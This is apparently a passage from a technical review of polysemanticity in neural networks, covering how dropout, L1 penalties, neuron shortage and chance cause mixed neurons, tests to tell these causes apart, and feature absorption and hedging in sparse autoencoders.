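Dropout should make individual neurons more meaningful, according to an old argument. In Plettscher's summary of the 2012 paper that introduced dropout, Hinton and colleagues reasoned that a neuron can't rely on particular other neurons when any of them may be missing, so it has to learn something useful in many different combinations. But a neuron could still be useful for two unrelated things, so testing the argument requires an experiment on single neurons.

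Plettscher built artificial data using a network with random weights. The activations of its hidden neurons are the features, and its two outputs are the correct answers. An encoder compresses the features into 5 or 10 numbers, and the network under study has to predict the two answers from these numbers alone. The experimenter generates the features and can therefore change one at a time to see which neurons respond.

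Let g_ki be the change in the activation of neuron k when feature i goes from 0 to 1 and all other features stay at 0. For a ReLU network, Plettscher's score for neuron k is in effect

Σ_i |g_ki| / max_i |g_ki|

A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 2, as does a neuron with responses of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The score doesn't require a threshold for what counts as a response, but neurons with very different response patterns can get the same score. A neuron with one response of 1 and twenty of 0.05 also scores 2, although most researchers would call it nearly monosemantic.

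The thesis contains two experiments with linear networks and four with ReLU networks. Plettscher trained each network both without dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.5 on every hidden layer. The average score in the ReLU networks changed as follows during training.

| Features | Inputs | Neurons in the hidden layers | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 64, 16, 16 | fell | fell |
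| 32 | 10 | 128, 32 | rose | rose |
| 64 | 10 | 256, 64, 64 | rose by about 6% | fell by about 19% |
| 128 | 10 | 512, 128, 128 | rose, then fell | rose, then fell |

Plettscher concludes that dropout had little effect on the direction of change, although the changes tended to be steeper with it. The experiment with 64 features is an exception. Its two networks have the same shape and probably started with similar scores. If they did, the neurons in the network with dropout ended up about a quarter less mixed. But the experiment compares only two networks, so their random starting weights could explain the difference.

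Every hidden layer had at least as many neurons as there were features, and the first had four times as many, but there were fewer inputs than features. In a linear network with 32 features and 10 inputs, a neuron's response to the 32 features is a weighted sum of 10 fixed patterns, one for each input. By choosing the 10 weights, training can usually cancel the neuron's response to at most nine features. The neuron will still respond to at least 23 features, however many neurons the layer has.

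A ReLU network can in principle separate features that share inputs, but this is hard when many of them are on at once. With 32 features that are each on about 30 percent of the time, nearly ten are on in a typical example, about as many as the network has inputs. The task also hardly requires separating them, because the network only has to produce two numbers. These experiments therefore measure how dropout affects neurons that would almost certainly mix features even without it.

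Plettscher also calculated how fully each network represented the features. Most scores were close to the maximum of 1, but this doesn't show that the features were separate. The calculation divides each neuron into shares according to its responses, adds up the shares each feature receives, and caps each feature's total at 1. If a network had 160 neurons that all responded equally to 32 features, each feature's total would be 5, which the cap would reduce to 1, so the network would get a perfect score even though every neuron was completely mixed.

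The thesis mainly studies pruning, which here means removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and then retraining. If fewer neurons have to represent the same features, the average neuron should become more mixed. In one linear network without dropout, the score rose by more than 5 percent after pruning removed about 70 percent of the parameters. But in the ReLU network with 32 features, the score fell by about 5 percent without dropout and by 11 percent with it. Plettscher suggests that the pruned networks may have mainly represented the most relevant features. As with dropout, a network that loses neurons can represent fewer features instead of fitting them all into the remaining neurons.

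### Comparisons of L1 and L2 penalties

The clearest experiment on L1 penalties is still the one by Lecomte and colleagues. Under their account, an L2 penalty should not place opposite-signed pairs of features on single neurons in the same way, because it has no threshold that removes small weights.

An informal, unreviewed experiment published on a personal website compared L1 and L2 penalties on the weights of small networks with 8 input features and hidden layers of 12 neurons, with ten runs per setting. Interference between features was reportedly 17.9 percent lower with L2 than with L1, but the L1 networks used ReLU and the L2 networks used GELU, a smoother activation function. Two other settings differed only in the penalty, and their interference scores were 9.11 with L1 and 8.35 with L2, a difference of about 8 percent. The scores in the main L1 setting had a standard deviation of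 about 1.4 between runs. If the spread was similar in these two settings, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

The networks also differed in how well they had learned the task. In the pair that differs only in the penalty, the average training error was about four times as large with L1 as with L2. An overly strong L1 penalty could have caused the larger error, and it might also have caused part of the difference in interference.

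The measure is a poor test of the theory. It comes from the overlaps between the 16 directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer of 12 neurons. Sixteen directions can't all be at right angles in 12 dimensions, so the autoencoder itself adds overlap if it uses all of them. The average overlap between two directions, measured as the absolute cosine of their angle, was 0.25 to 0.31 in all settings, and random directions in 12 dimensions would give about 0.24. The measure also doesn't show how many features each neuron responds to. The features were correlated in groups, so some mixing may have reflected real relationships in the data. The experiment gives at most a weak reason to suspect that L2 produces less overlap in layers with neurons to spare.

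A sparsity penalty can also produce mixing without relying on chance. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows, under toy-model assumptions, that a sparse autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by merging concepts that often occur together. Suppose two concepts at right angles are both present at strength 1. Separate directions need activations of 1 and 1, which give an L1 penalty of 2. A single direction halfway between them needs one activation of 1.41, so merging lowers the penalty. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, the penalty is the same with or without mixing. Merging also needs concepts that occur together, whereas chance sharing works best for features that never do.

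### More redundancy with less superposition

Redundancy and superposition are different properties, and dropout can raise redundancy while lowering superposition. The greater redundancy that Marshall and Kirchner found with dropout therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the smaller number of features in the toy autoencoder and the parity task.

Marshall and Kirchner also found evidence for redundancy beyond the eigenspectrum. They took random weighted sums of a layer's activations and measured how much of the variation in the network's input these sums could explain. If 100 neurons all carry the same signal, one random sum recovers it, but if they carry 100 independent signals of equal strength, three random sums recover only about 3 percent of the variation. In the trained networks, the share explained rose with the dropout rate. This makes it less likely that dropout simply destroyed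 information, although the share could also rise if only the strongest, coarsest features of the images remained.

Suppose a layer has eight neurons and the data contain twelve equally active features. Without dropout, the network might store all twelve in superposition. With dropout, it might keep only the four most useful features and make each of them redundant. It could do this in two ways:

| Code | Features stored | ψ | Neurons per feature | Features per neuron |
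|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, no dropout | 12 | 1.5 | varies | at least 2 on some neurons |
| Dropout, separate copies | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dropout, shared neurons | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

In the code with shared neurons, two features use the first four neurons, with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the other two features use the remaining four neurons in the same way. All four encodings are at right angles to each other, so there is no superposition, yet every neuron responds to two features. In the code with separate copies, every neuron is monosemantic. Both codes are more redundant than the original and have the same lower ψ, so we can't tell which one a network has learned from a rise in redundancy or a fall in ψ.

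A commenter on *Superposition and Dropout* suggested that in a network with many layers, dropout could reduce superposition within each layer while increasing redundancy between layers. Experiments on the toy autoencoder can't test this because it has only one hidden layer.

No experiment described here directly shows dropout making neurons polysemantic when there are neurons to spare. The parity-task networks had enough neurons, but F doesn't measure how mixed their meanings are. Plettscher did measure this, but the compressed inputs made mixing hard to avoid, and dropout had no consistent effect on the amount of mixing. The direct evidence for mixing without a shortage of neurons comes from toy networks with an L1 penalty or added noise.

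## How to tell the causes apart in a given network

Suppose a neuron in an image classifier is most active for pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. Any of four causes could produce this: rotation, a shortage of neurons, chance at initialisation, or redundancy under dropout. To find out which one did, a researcher has to measure something else about the network or retrain it with something changed. In a language model, the researcher should first check whether the neuron has mixed meanings at all.

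### Words with two senses

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, from April 2026, measured how much of the apparent mixing comes from ambiguous words such as "bank". It tested nine language models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 words that each have two clearly different senses. The experiments recorded how similar the neurons' activity was for pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither.

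In all nine models, two senses of one word produced more similar activity than two synonyms did. The size of the effect is the ratio

R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

where each term is an average similarity. When R is above zero, sharing a word makes activity more similar than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2 it was 0.74 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last, so the later layers separate the senses better.

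Neurons that detect word forms inflate measures of mixing. For neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form, though this figure covers only ambiguous words. Correcting the score for word detectors reclassified 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4 percent on average across layers. The correction is conservative, but most of the flagged neurons still count as polysemantic after it.

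Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Of their features that were active for these words, between 18 and 36 percent responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary with four times as many features did no better. However, a feature that responds about equally to both senses of a word isn't necessarily a detector for that word. One such feature did so for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on almost half of all inputs, so it can't stand for any one of those words.

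A simple check is to test the neuron on synonyms. If it detects the word "bank", it should be inactive for "lender" and "riverside", but if it mixes the concepts of a financial bank and a riverbank, it should respond to both.

### Counting recoverable features

If the neuron really is mixed, the next thing to establish is whether the layer holds more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues, whose survey appeared in September 2026, set a standard of proof for this. By their definition, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

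1. The direction of each feature overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, measures how accurately the decoder recovers that feature. The packing degree is the size of the largest set of recoverable features divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more recoverable features than neurons.

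The result depends heavily on the decoder. Take two independent features that share one neuron with opposite signs and are each on with probability p. A decoder with a ReLU recovers each of them with

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is 0.947 when p is 5 percent. If the required accuracy is 0.9, both features count and the packing degree is 2. If it is 0.95, neither counts and the packing degree is zero. It is also zero for a linear decoder at either accuracy, because no linear decoder exceeds 0.5 here. A claim of superposition therefore has to state both the decoder and the accuracy.

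The packing degree also distinguishes a shortage of neurons from chance collisions. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues with 256 features and 1,024 neurons, about 16 pairs of features share a neuron. These 32 features meet both conditions, but the packing degree is only 32/1,024, or 0.03. For the pentagon it is 2.5, provided the features are sparse enough to recover. (The measure ψ can't replace this count, because it doesn't test whether a decoder recovers anything.)

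A packing degree above 1 is strong evidence of superposition, but one below 1 is harder to interpret. The decoder may have missed some features. Even if the feature count is right, Shi and colleagues state that spare width doesn't identify the cause, since neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. A layer with more neurons than features may also have too few neurons to hold the extra copies of features that dropout encourages.

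### What each cause predicts

In toy models, the angles between feature directions can help tell the causes apart. Rotation keeps the directions at 90 degrees to each other, and a chance collision puts two of them at 180 degrees. Redundancy doesn't determine the angles, because features that share several neurons can still be at right angles.

Deleting a neuron helps distinguish redundancy from rotation. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees on two neurons, deleting the first neuron leaves one that responds identically to both features, so its output doesn't show which feature is on. But if the two features share four neurons, with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), deleting the last neuron still gives a reading of 0.75 for the feature that is on and 0.25 for the other.

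Redundancy also changes how overall performance falls as neurons are deleted at random. When each feature has a single neuron, deletion removes features in proportion to the number of neurons deleted, but when each feature has copies in other neurons, it removes few at first. Performance therefore barely falls at first and drops steeply later. Separate copies and shared neurons can both produce this pattern, so it is evidence of redundancy but not of mixing.

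Retraining with a new random seed tests chance most directly. In the toy network with an L1 penalty, a given pair of features shares a neuron with probability 1/(2m). Multiplying this by the expected number of shared neurons, n²/4m, gives the number of pairs that two training runs should have in common:

n²/(8m²)

When m is at least n, the expected number of pairs that recur by chance is at most 1/8, so even one or two recurring pairs would be hard to explain that way.

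A shortage of neurons can make the same features overlap in training runs from every random seed or from hardly any, depending on the data. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues in which adversarial attacks designed for one network also fooled independently trained ones, to the extent that the networks' feature directions overlapped in similar ways. This transfer rose from 5 to 98 percent as correlations in the data left less freedom in how to arrange the features. In the same experiments, the directions became orthogonal once the layer was as wide as the number of features, as the shortage explanation predicts.

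The last test is to retrain the network from the same starting weights without the penalty or the dropout. Retraining is necessary because switching off the penalty at the end of training would leave the toy network's shared pairs in place.

| Test | Rotation | Shortage of neurons | Chance | Redundancy under dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count recoverable features | At most m | More than m | At most m | Usually at most m |
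| Measure angles | 90°, but not along the neuron axes | Many pairs not at 90° | 180° for pairs on one neuron, 90° for most others | Can be 90°, with each feature on several neurons |
| Widen the layer, keeping the same features | Mixing remains | Superposition ends once m reaches n | Mixed neurons decline as 1/m | Less need to share once separate copies fit |
| Change the seed | Different mixtures | Same pairs only if the data favour them | Same pairs almost never | Redundancy recurs, but the pairs may not |
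| Retrain without the penalty or dropout | Mixing remains | Mixing remains | Without the penalty, many small weights replace the shared pairs | Without dropout, there are fewer copies and less sharing |
| Delete neurons | Several features weaken at once | Several features weaken at once | Both features on a shared neuron vanish | Little loss at first, then a steep fall |

The column for chance describes the toy network with an L1 penalty. If features are randomly assigned to neurons in some other way, the angles and numbers could differ.

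### One neuron worked through

A hypothetical toy network has 400 known features and 1,000 hidden neurons whose activations can be negative. Its designer trained it with an L1 penalty on activations and a low dropout rate. One neuron has a weight of 0.99 on the feature "dog" and −0.98 on "aeroplane".

The network's own decoder recovers all 400 features with high accuracy. The network has more than 400 neurons, so a shortage of neurons is not the cause. The two features that share a neuron have zero weight on every other neuron, which puts them at 180 degrees to each other and rules out rotation. When the researcher deletes the shared neuron, both features disappear and the other 398 are unaffected. Neither feature had a copy elsewhere, so redundancy probably isn't the reason they share a neuron.

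Next, the researcher trains 20 networks with new seeds, and dog and aeroplane don't share a neuron in any of them. This is what chance predicts, since the probability of the pair recurring in 20 runs would be about 1 percent, but rotation would also produce different mixtures each time. Retraining from the original starting weights without dropout brings the pair back, but retraining from them without the L1 penalty doesn't. Doubling the width reduces the number of mixed neurons from 41 to 19, close to the 40 and 20 that the formula predicts. Together, these results point to chance combined with the L1 penalty.

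Different results would have changed the diagnosis. If both features had survived the deletion and had stopped sharing neurons in a network retrained without dropout, redundancy would have been the better explanation. If the neuron had responded positively to both dogs and aeroplanes, the simple chance account would not have worked, because that account applies only when the two responses have opposite signs.

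### Tests that work without known features

Most of this diagnosis requires knowing the features. Without a list of them, a researcher can't count how many are recoverable, measure the angles between them or check whether the same pair shares a neuron under a new seed. In their strict form, these tests work only in toy models. The width test has a further problem in real networks, because a wider network may learn more features, raising n along with m.

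Researchers can estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, but the estimates may be misleading. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations even when their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Finding many plausible-looking features therefore doesn't show how many features can be recovered.

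Measuring overall performance after deleting neurons doesn't require knowing the network's features, and neither does measuring the eigenspectrum of a layer's activations. However, the eigenspectrum has to be compared between networks trained with different dropout rates. Marshall and Kirchner found some redundancy even in a network trained without dropout, mostly in its early and late layers, so a steep spectrum in a single network isn't evidence that dropout caused it.

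### Neurons that recur across seeds

Researchers can also compare neurons between networks without knowing their features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other version's layers. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

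Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium passed, a little over 1 percent. The share was about 4 percent in GPT-2 Small and a little over 1 percent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Most of these universal neurons were easy to interpret. Many responded to one word, a letter of the alphabet or a topic such as medicine. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron for a single rare feature.

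Chance could explain the low share of universal neurons, but rotation would also give each network different mixtures, and so could a shortage of neurons. The universal neurons aren't evidence against chance, because most of them seem to be monosemantic and chance is an explanation for mixed neurons.

The correlation measure also can't show directly whether pairs of features recur. Suppose a neuron responds equally to two independent features, A and B. It correlates at about 0.71 with a neuron for A alone and at 0.5 with a neuron that mixes A with a third feature. After subtracting the baseline, the neuron might pass in the first case and would probably fail in the second, although B has moved to a different neuron in both.

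The shape of a neuron's activity distribution is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that were not universal typically had an input distribution close to a bell curve, with a kurtosis of about 3. A neuron in the L1 toy network that holds two features, each on 5 percent of the time, has a kurtosis of about 10. Many small, independent contributions would produce a bell curve, so most GPT-2 neurons don't resemble the toy neurons that hold just two sparse features.

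Gurnee and colleagues also found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate others in the same network, which could be a sign of redundancy. They considered dropout as a cause, but these models apply it to the whole layer's output, not to the neurons' activations. Very few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, which they took as support for two other possibilities. The neurons may share a common feature but differ in their rarer ones, or they may make independent errors that partly cancel when the network combines them.

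A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 Small models. Their share rose from 4.74 percent after 100,000 steps to 5.71 percent after 300,000, and over 80 percent of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This persistence fits the idea that neurons take on their roles early, but it also fits any other explanation in which the network changes less as training goes on.

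Deleting all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas deleting all the others reportedly changed them very little. It would be surprising if GPT-2 hardly needed about 94 percent of these neurons, so the result needs independent confirmation. Nandan and colleagues also deleted each group all at once, so their results don't show how the predictions change as more neurons are deleted, which would reveal redundancy.

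### Overlaps shared by different models

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge chance as an explanation in *Signal in the Noise*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, two small language models from different families. They then looked for pairs of features that overlapped strongly in both models but whose descriptions seemed unrelated, such as locations and programming data types.

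Two language models each checked 459,229 such pairs for a less obvious connection. At least one of them found a plausible connection for only 27.7 percent of the pairs. In a separate test on 3,800 pairs, a language model compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping one whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It judged the strongly overlapping pair more related 64.3 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. So some of the pairs are probably related in ways their descriptions miss.

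The shared overlaps also had some effect in larger models. Gong and colleagues put text that activated one feature of a pair before a prompt and checked whether words related to the other feature entered the model's 30 most likely next words. In Llama-3.1-70B, this worked for locations 28.2 percent of the time, compared with 24.5 percent for random text. For science words in Gemma-2-9B, the rates were essentially the same, at 20.4 and 20.2 percent, and several other kinds of feature showed no clear transfer.

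If unrelated features overlapped only by chance, we would not expect them to overlap in the same way in separately trained models. But it is hard to judge the number of matches without knowing how many would occur by chance. A dictionary of 32,768 features, the size used here, contains about 537 million pairs in a single layer, and the criteria for matching pairs between models were fairly loose. Shared words could also explain some matches, because a description based on meaning can miss a word that two features have in common.

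Gong and colleagues conclude that their results challenge theories in which polysemanticity is an accident of training. They include Marshall and Kirchner's theory among these, which seems wrong because redundancy in that theory is a useful response to noise. The results do count against the view that chance alone decides which features overlap in these models. They are less relevant to the mechanism Lecomte and colleagues describe, in which features share a neuron even though other neurons are free. Gong and colleagues measured overlaps between directions in layers that may well have more features than neurons, where correlations in the data can make the same overlaps recur.

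## How much dropout and L1 explain in language models and sparse autoencoders

Most of the evidence on dropout and L1 penalties comes from small networks. How much of it applies to language models depends first on whether developers train them with either technique.

Dropout can explain mixed meanings only in language models that were trained with it, and its use has changed over time. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) describe leaving it out as the recent trend for very large models. They report that GPT-2, BERT and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas LLaMA's developers don't mention using any. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, but large language models are usually trained on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it. For cases where data are scarce, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019)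 proposed a dropout rate that is zero during the first pass through the data and rises with further passes.

L1 penalties are not a standard part of language-model training. Developers more often use weight decay, which acts like an L2 penalty and so shouldn't produce the winner-take-all process of the toy network.

GPT-2's dropout acts on a layer's summed output, not on individual neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, this output is 1,024 numbers. Suppose a neuron contributes equally to all of them and a later layer adds these contributions up. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the total varies by about 1 percent, compared with 33 percent if dropout removed the whole neuron at the same rate. A second neuron with the same output wouldn't reduce this variation, because dropout would remove the same parts of both contributions. Dropout may still affect how GPT-2 spreads information over the 1,024 numbers, but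 it does little to encourage duplicate neurons.

Newer models seem to have mixed activity too. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.2-1B and described language model activations in general as polysemantic. If Meta trained Llama without dropout, which the missing figure suggests but doesn't prove, then language models can have polysemantic neurons without it. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are firmer evidence that neither dropout nor an L1 penalty is necessary, since those networks had mixed neurons without either.

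Dropout could still cause many mixed neurons even if they also form without it, just as smoking causes most lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it. To find out how much dropout contributes, researchers would have to train the same language model with and without it and count the mixed neurons in each.

### Language models trained with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues did the training half of this experiment, training versions of BERT and of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates and using each text once. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training also made the models worse.

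They tested how easily they could edit facts stored in the BERT models, but didn't examine individual neurons. One editing method, MEND, trains a small extra network to turn an ordinary training update into a targeted change to the weights. It succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, once those models had trained for long enough. Another method, ReFT, changes the activations instead of the weights, and it worked about equally well on models trained with and without dropout.

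The proposed explanation is that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact, so an edit that changes one copy can miss the others. This fits the theory that dropout favours redundancy, but nobody has looked for the copies. The models without dropout may instead have been easier to edit because they were better language models. Even if the copies exist, each could have its own neurons, so they would not show that dropout gives neurons mixed meanings.

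Liu and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could now compare how mixed the neurons are.

### Language models with very few weights

Some experimental language models have a much stricter sparsity constraint than an L1 penalty. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

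The researchers measured how readable the models were by removing everything a model didn't need for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

Part of the circuit for quotation marks resembles the toy network of Lecomte and colleagues. One channel is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one, so two features that never occur at the same position share a channel with opposite signs. But here the features are two values of one property, the type of quotation mark, so the channel has a single sensible meaning. Finding two features with opposite signs on one neuron is therefore not enough to show that they collided by chance.

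A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

These results suggest that sparsity reduces mixing in language models but doesn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in the more complex circuits were often still spread over several neurons or channels that also had other functions. They suggest two possible reasons, both versions of the shortage explanation: a little superposition may be useful to the model, or the models may have been too narrow, with thousands of neurons per layer, whereas sparse autoencoders can have millions of units.

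The experiments don't test chance collisions well, because the training differs from the toy model in ways that should make an unlucky start easier to undo. In the toy network, the L1 penalty acts on random weights from the first step, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. Gao and colleagues started with all the weights in use and removed them gradually over the first half of training, so the network had already learned a good deal before most weights were removed. They also kept computing updates for the zeroed weights, and a large enough update could bring one back. Code also contains many features at once, so two features that share a neuron can interfere, which never happens with one-hot inputs.

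The method takes too much computation for ordinary use. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability.

### How a sparse autoencoder absorbs a feature

An L1 penalty is common in sparse autoencoders, where its purpose is to separate features. A sparse autoencoder has its own hidden neurons, or units, usually many more than the layer it is trying to explain. If a is the layer's activations, a' is the reconstruction and f_k is the activation of unit k, its loss is

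L = |a − a'|² + λ Σ_k f_k

The activations f_k are never negative, so their sum is the L1 penalty. Each active unit adds its own direction, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. In the comparison below, all these directions have length 1.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that the L1 penalty can merge features when one always accompanies another. Their main example is the word "short", which also has the feature "starts with S". Let s and t be perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and "short". The layer's activation is s for another S word, such as "sand", and s + t for "short".

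The obvious solution gives each feature a unit, so both units are active for "short". A cheaper solution keeps s as the direction of unit 1 and gives unit 2 the direction halfway between s and t:

f_1 = ReLU((s − t) · a)

f_2 = ReLU(√2 t · a)

For "sand", unit 1 has activation 1 and unit 2 has activation 0. For "short", the two parts of unit 1's input cancel, and unit 2 has activation 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect.

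| Word | Penalty with separate units | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | λ | λ |
| "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Training therefore favours the second solution. A researcher looking at unit 1 would probably label it "starts with S" and might never notice that it ignores "short".

A sparse autoencoder can mix features in one unit even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. In a toy experiment with four features and four units, the autoencoder found all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the unit for the specific feature absorbed the general one, while the other two units stayed correct.

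The "short" example comes from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One unit detected most words starting with S but not "short", which activated a different unit. Switching off that second unit strongly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the second unit's direction, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect, so it had been supplying the information that "short" starts with S. They found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

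Absorption isn't quite polysemanticity in the usual sense, because the second unit responds only to "short" and the two features it adds to the reconstruction are related.

A strong penalty can also merge in the other direction, replacing several specific concepts with a general one. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a penalty that charges a fixed price λ per active unit, whatever its activation. Suppose k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are present together, and ignoring what is distinctive about each adds α² to the error. Separate units cost kλ, while one shared "fruit" unit costs λ + kα². The shared unit is cheaper when

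λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, for example, merging two concepts pays when λ is above 0.5, and merging four pays when it is above 0.33.

### Hedging with too few units

A sparse autoencoder can also mix features because it has too few units. *Feature Hedging* attributes this to the reconstruction error, not to the L1 penalty.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one unit for two features at right angles. The first feature occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs, both occur together in 10 percent, and the second never occurs alone. If the unit points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second whenever it occurs, and the expected squared error is 0.1. Turning the unit 17 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.07, because the error rises slightly on inputs with only the first feature but falls by more on inputs with both.

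In this case, an L1 penalty hardly changes the best direction. The penalty matters more when the second feature sometimes occurs alone, because a unit that responded to it would then be active more often. In one such experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the unit mixed the features under a weak penalty but represented only one of them under a strong penalty. So an L1 penalty can prevent mixing as well as cause it.

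Researchers tested for hedging in language-model sparse autoencoders by adding 64 new units to each autoencoder and continuing training. If an old unit had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own unit, the old unit's direction should shift as it lost that part. For Gemma-2-2B, the shifts were largest in autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer. They were smaller in wider autoencoders, but even at 65,536 units, the largest size tested, they were greater than expected from noise.

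Hedging falls under the shortage explanation, because a sparse autoencoder can have many more units than the layer has neurons but still fewer than the layer has features.

### The cost of keeping concepts separate

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, from May 2026, works out how often two concepts have to occur together for merging them to pay. In its toy model, concepts are at right angles and are either on, at strength 1, or off. A sparse autoencoder that keeps concepts separate must either use one active unit for each concept present or leave the concept out, which adds 1 to the squared error. So for these sparse autoencoders,

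average active units + average error = average number of concepts present

If inputs contain three concepts on average and the sparse autoencoder has two active units on average, the average error is 1. A unit that represents two concepts at once can reduce this error.

The simplest case has three concepts, A, B and C, and two units. One option is to represent B and C and ignore A. Another is to use one unit for A and B together, active only when both are present, and the other for C. The second option has the lower error when

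P(A and B) > P(B without A)

Put differently, merging pays when more than half of the inputs that contain B also contain A.

This condition differs from correlation. If all three concepts are independent and each is present 60 percent of the time, merging A and B lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.48. If each is present 5 percent of the time and A is present in 40 percent of the inputs that contain B, A and B are strongly correlated, but merging them raises the error from 0.05 to 0.06.

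*Feature Hedging* attributes mixing to correlation instead, and found none in a unit trained on two independent features. The difference may come from the bias, a constant that the sparse autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. The tradeoff paper's toy model has no biases, while in *Feature Hedging* the bias supplied the average amount of the feature that had no unit. The unit then only had to reconstruct departures from that average, and correlation measures whether two features depart from their averages together. Without a bias, the one-unit calculation above would predict mixing even for the independent features in that experiment.

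The threshold of one half is also specific to the toy model, where a unit must contain either all of a concept or none of it. In the earlier hedging example, the second feature appeared in only a quarter of the inputs containing the first, but mixing in a small amount of it still reduced the error. The general conclusion that merging helps only when concepts occur together is more reliable than the exact threshold. But the paper's worked example keeps only the few largest activations instead of using an L1 penalty, and it has fewer units than concepts, so it isn't evidence about an L1 penalty in a layer with neurons to spare.

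The paper also used its theory to test nine measures of how interpretable a sparse autoencoder is. Allowing more active units or more error should lower the minimum possible mixing, so a good measure should improve, but none of the nine clearly did. Scores based on a language model's explanations of the units got worse in 89 percent of comparisons for one type of sparse autoencoder. These results are a reason for caution with all nine measures, but they can't show that a measure is wrong, because the theory concerns the least mixed sparse autoencoder possible within each limit, and training may not find it.

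### Merging compared with chance collisions

Absorption and hedging differ from the chance collisions of the toy network in several ways.

| | Chance collision | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mix | Features that rarely or never meet | A feature and a more general one that always accompanies it | Correlated features |
| Shortage needed | No | No | Yes, of units |
| Effect of the L1 penalty | Leaves the total loss equal with or without sharing | Rewards merging | Sometimes prevents mixing |
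| Effect of more neurons or units | Fewer collisions | More absorption | Less hedging |

The starting weights also affect merging less than they affect chance collisions. In the tradeoff paper, a small sparse autoencoder with three units for four concepts starts out nearly monosemantic and becomes mixed during training because mixing lowers its error. Absorption and hedging should therefore tend to affect the same features in every training run.

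A sparse autoencoder could undo a chance collision like the one in the toy network. It can use one unit for positive activation of the shared neuron and another for negative activation, which separates the two features perfectly as long as only one is on. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both are on. Two features share a dimension with opposite signs and have strengths of 1 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, and the sparse autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0. This example has no L1 penalty, so the penalty didn't cause the error. The paper proves that a sparse autoencoder without an L1 penalty perfectly recovers every feature when the features are extremely sparse, but shows that it can fail otherwise.

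### Silencing neurons after training

Dropout can also be used to test language models after training. *Polysemantic Dropout* assumes that language models are redundant and that a specialised model is more redundant on questions from its own field. Silencing fewer neurons should therefore be enough to change its answers to questions outside that field.

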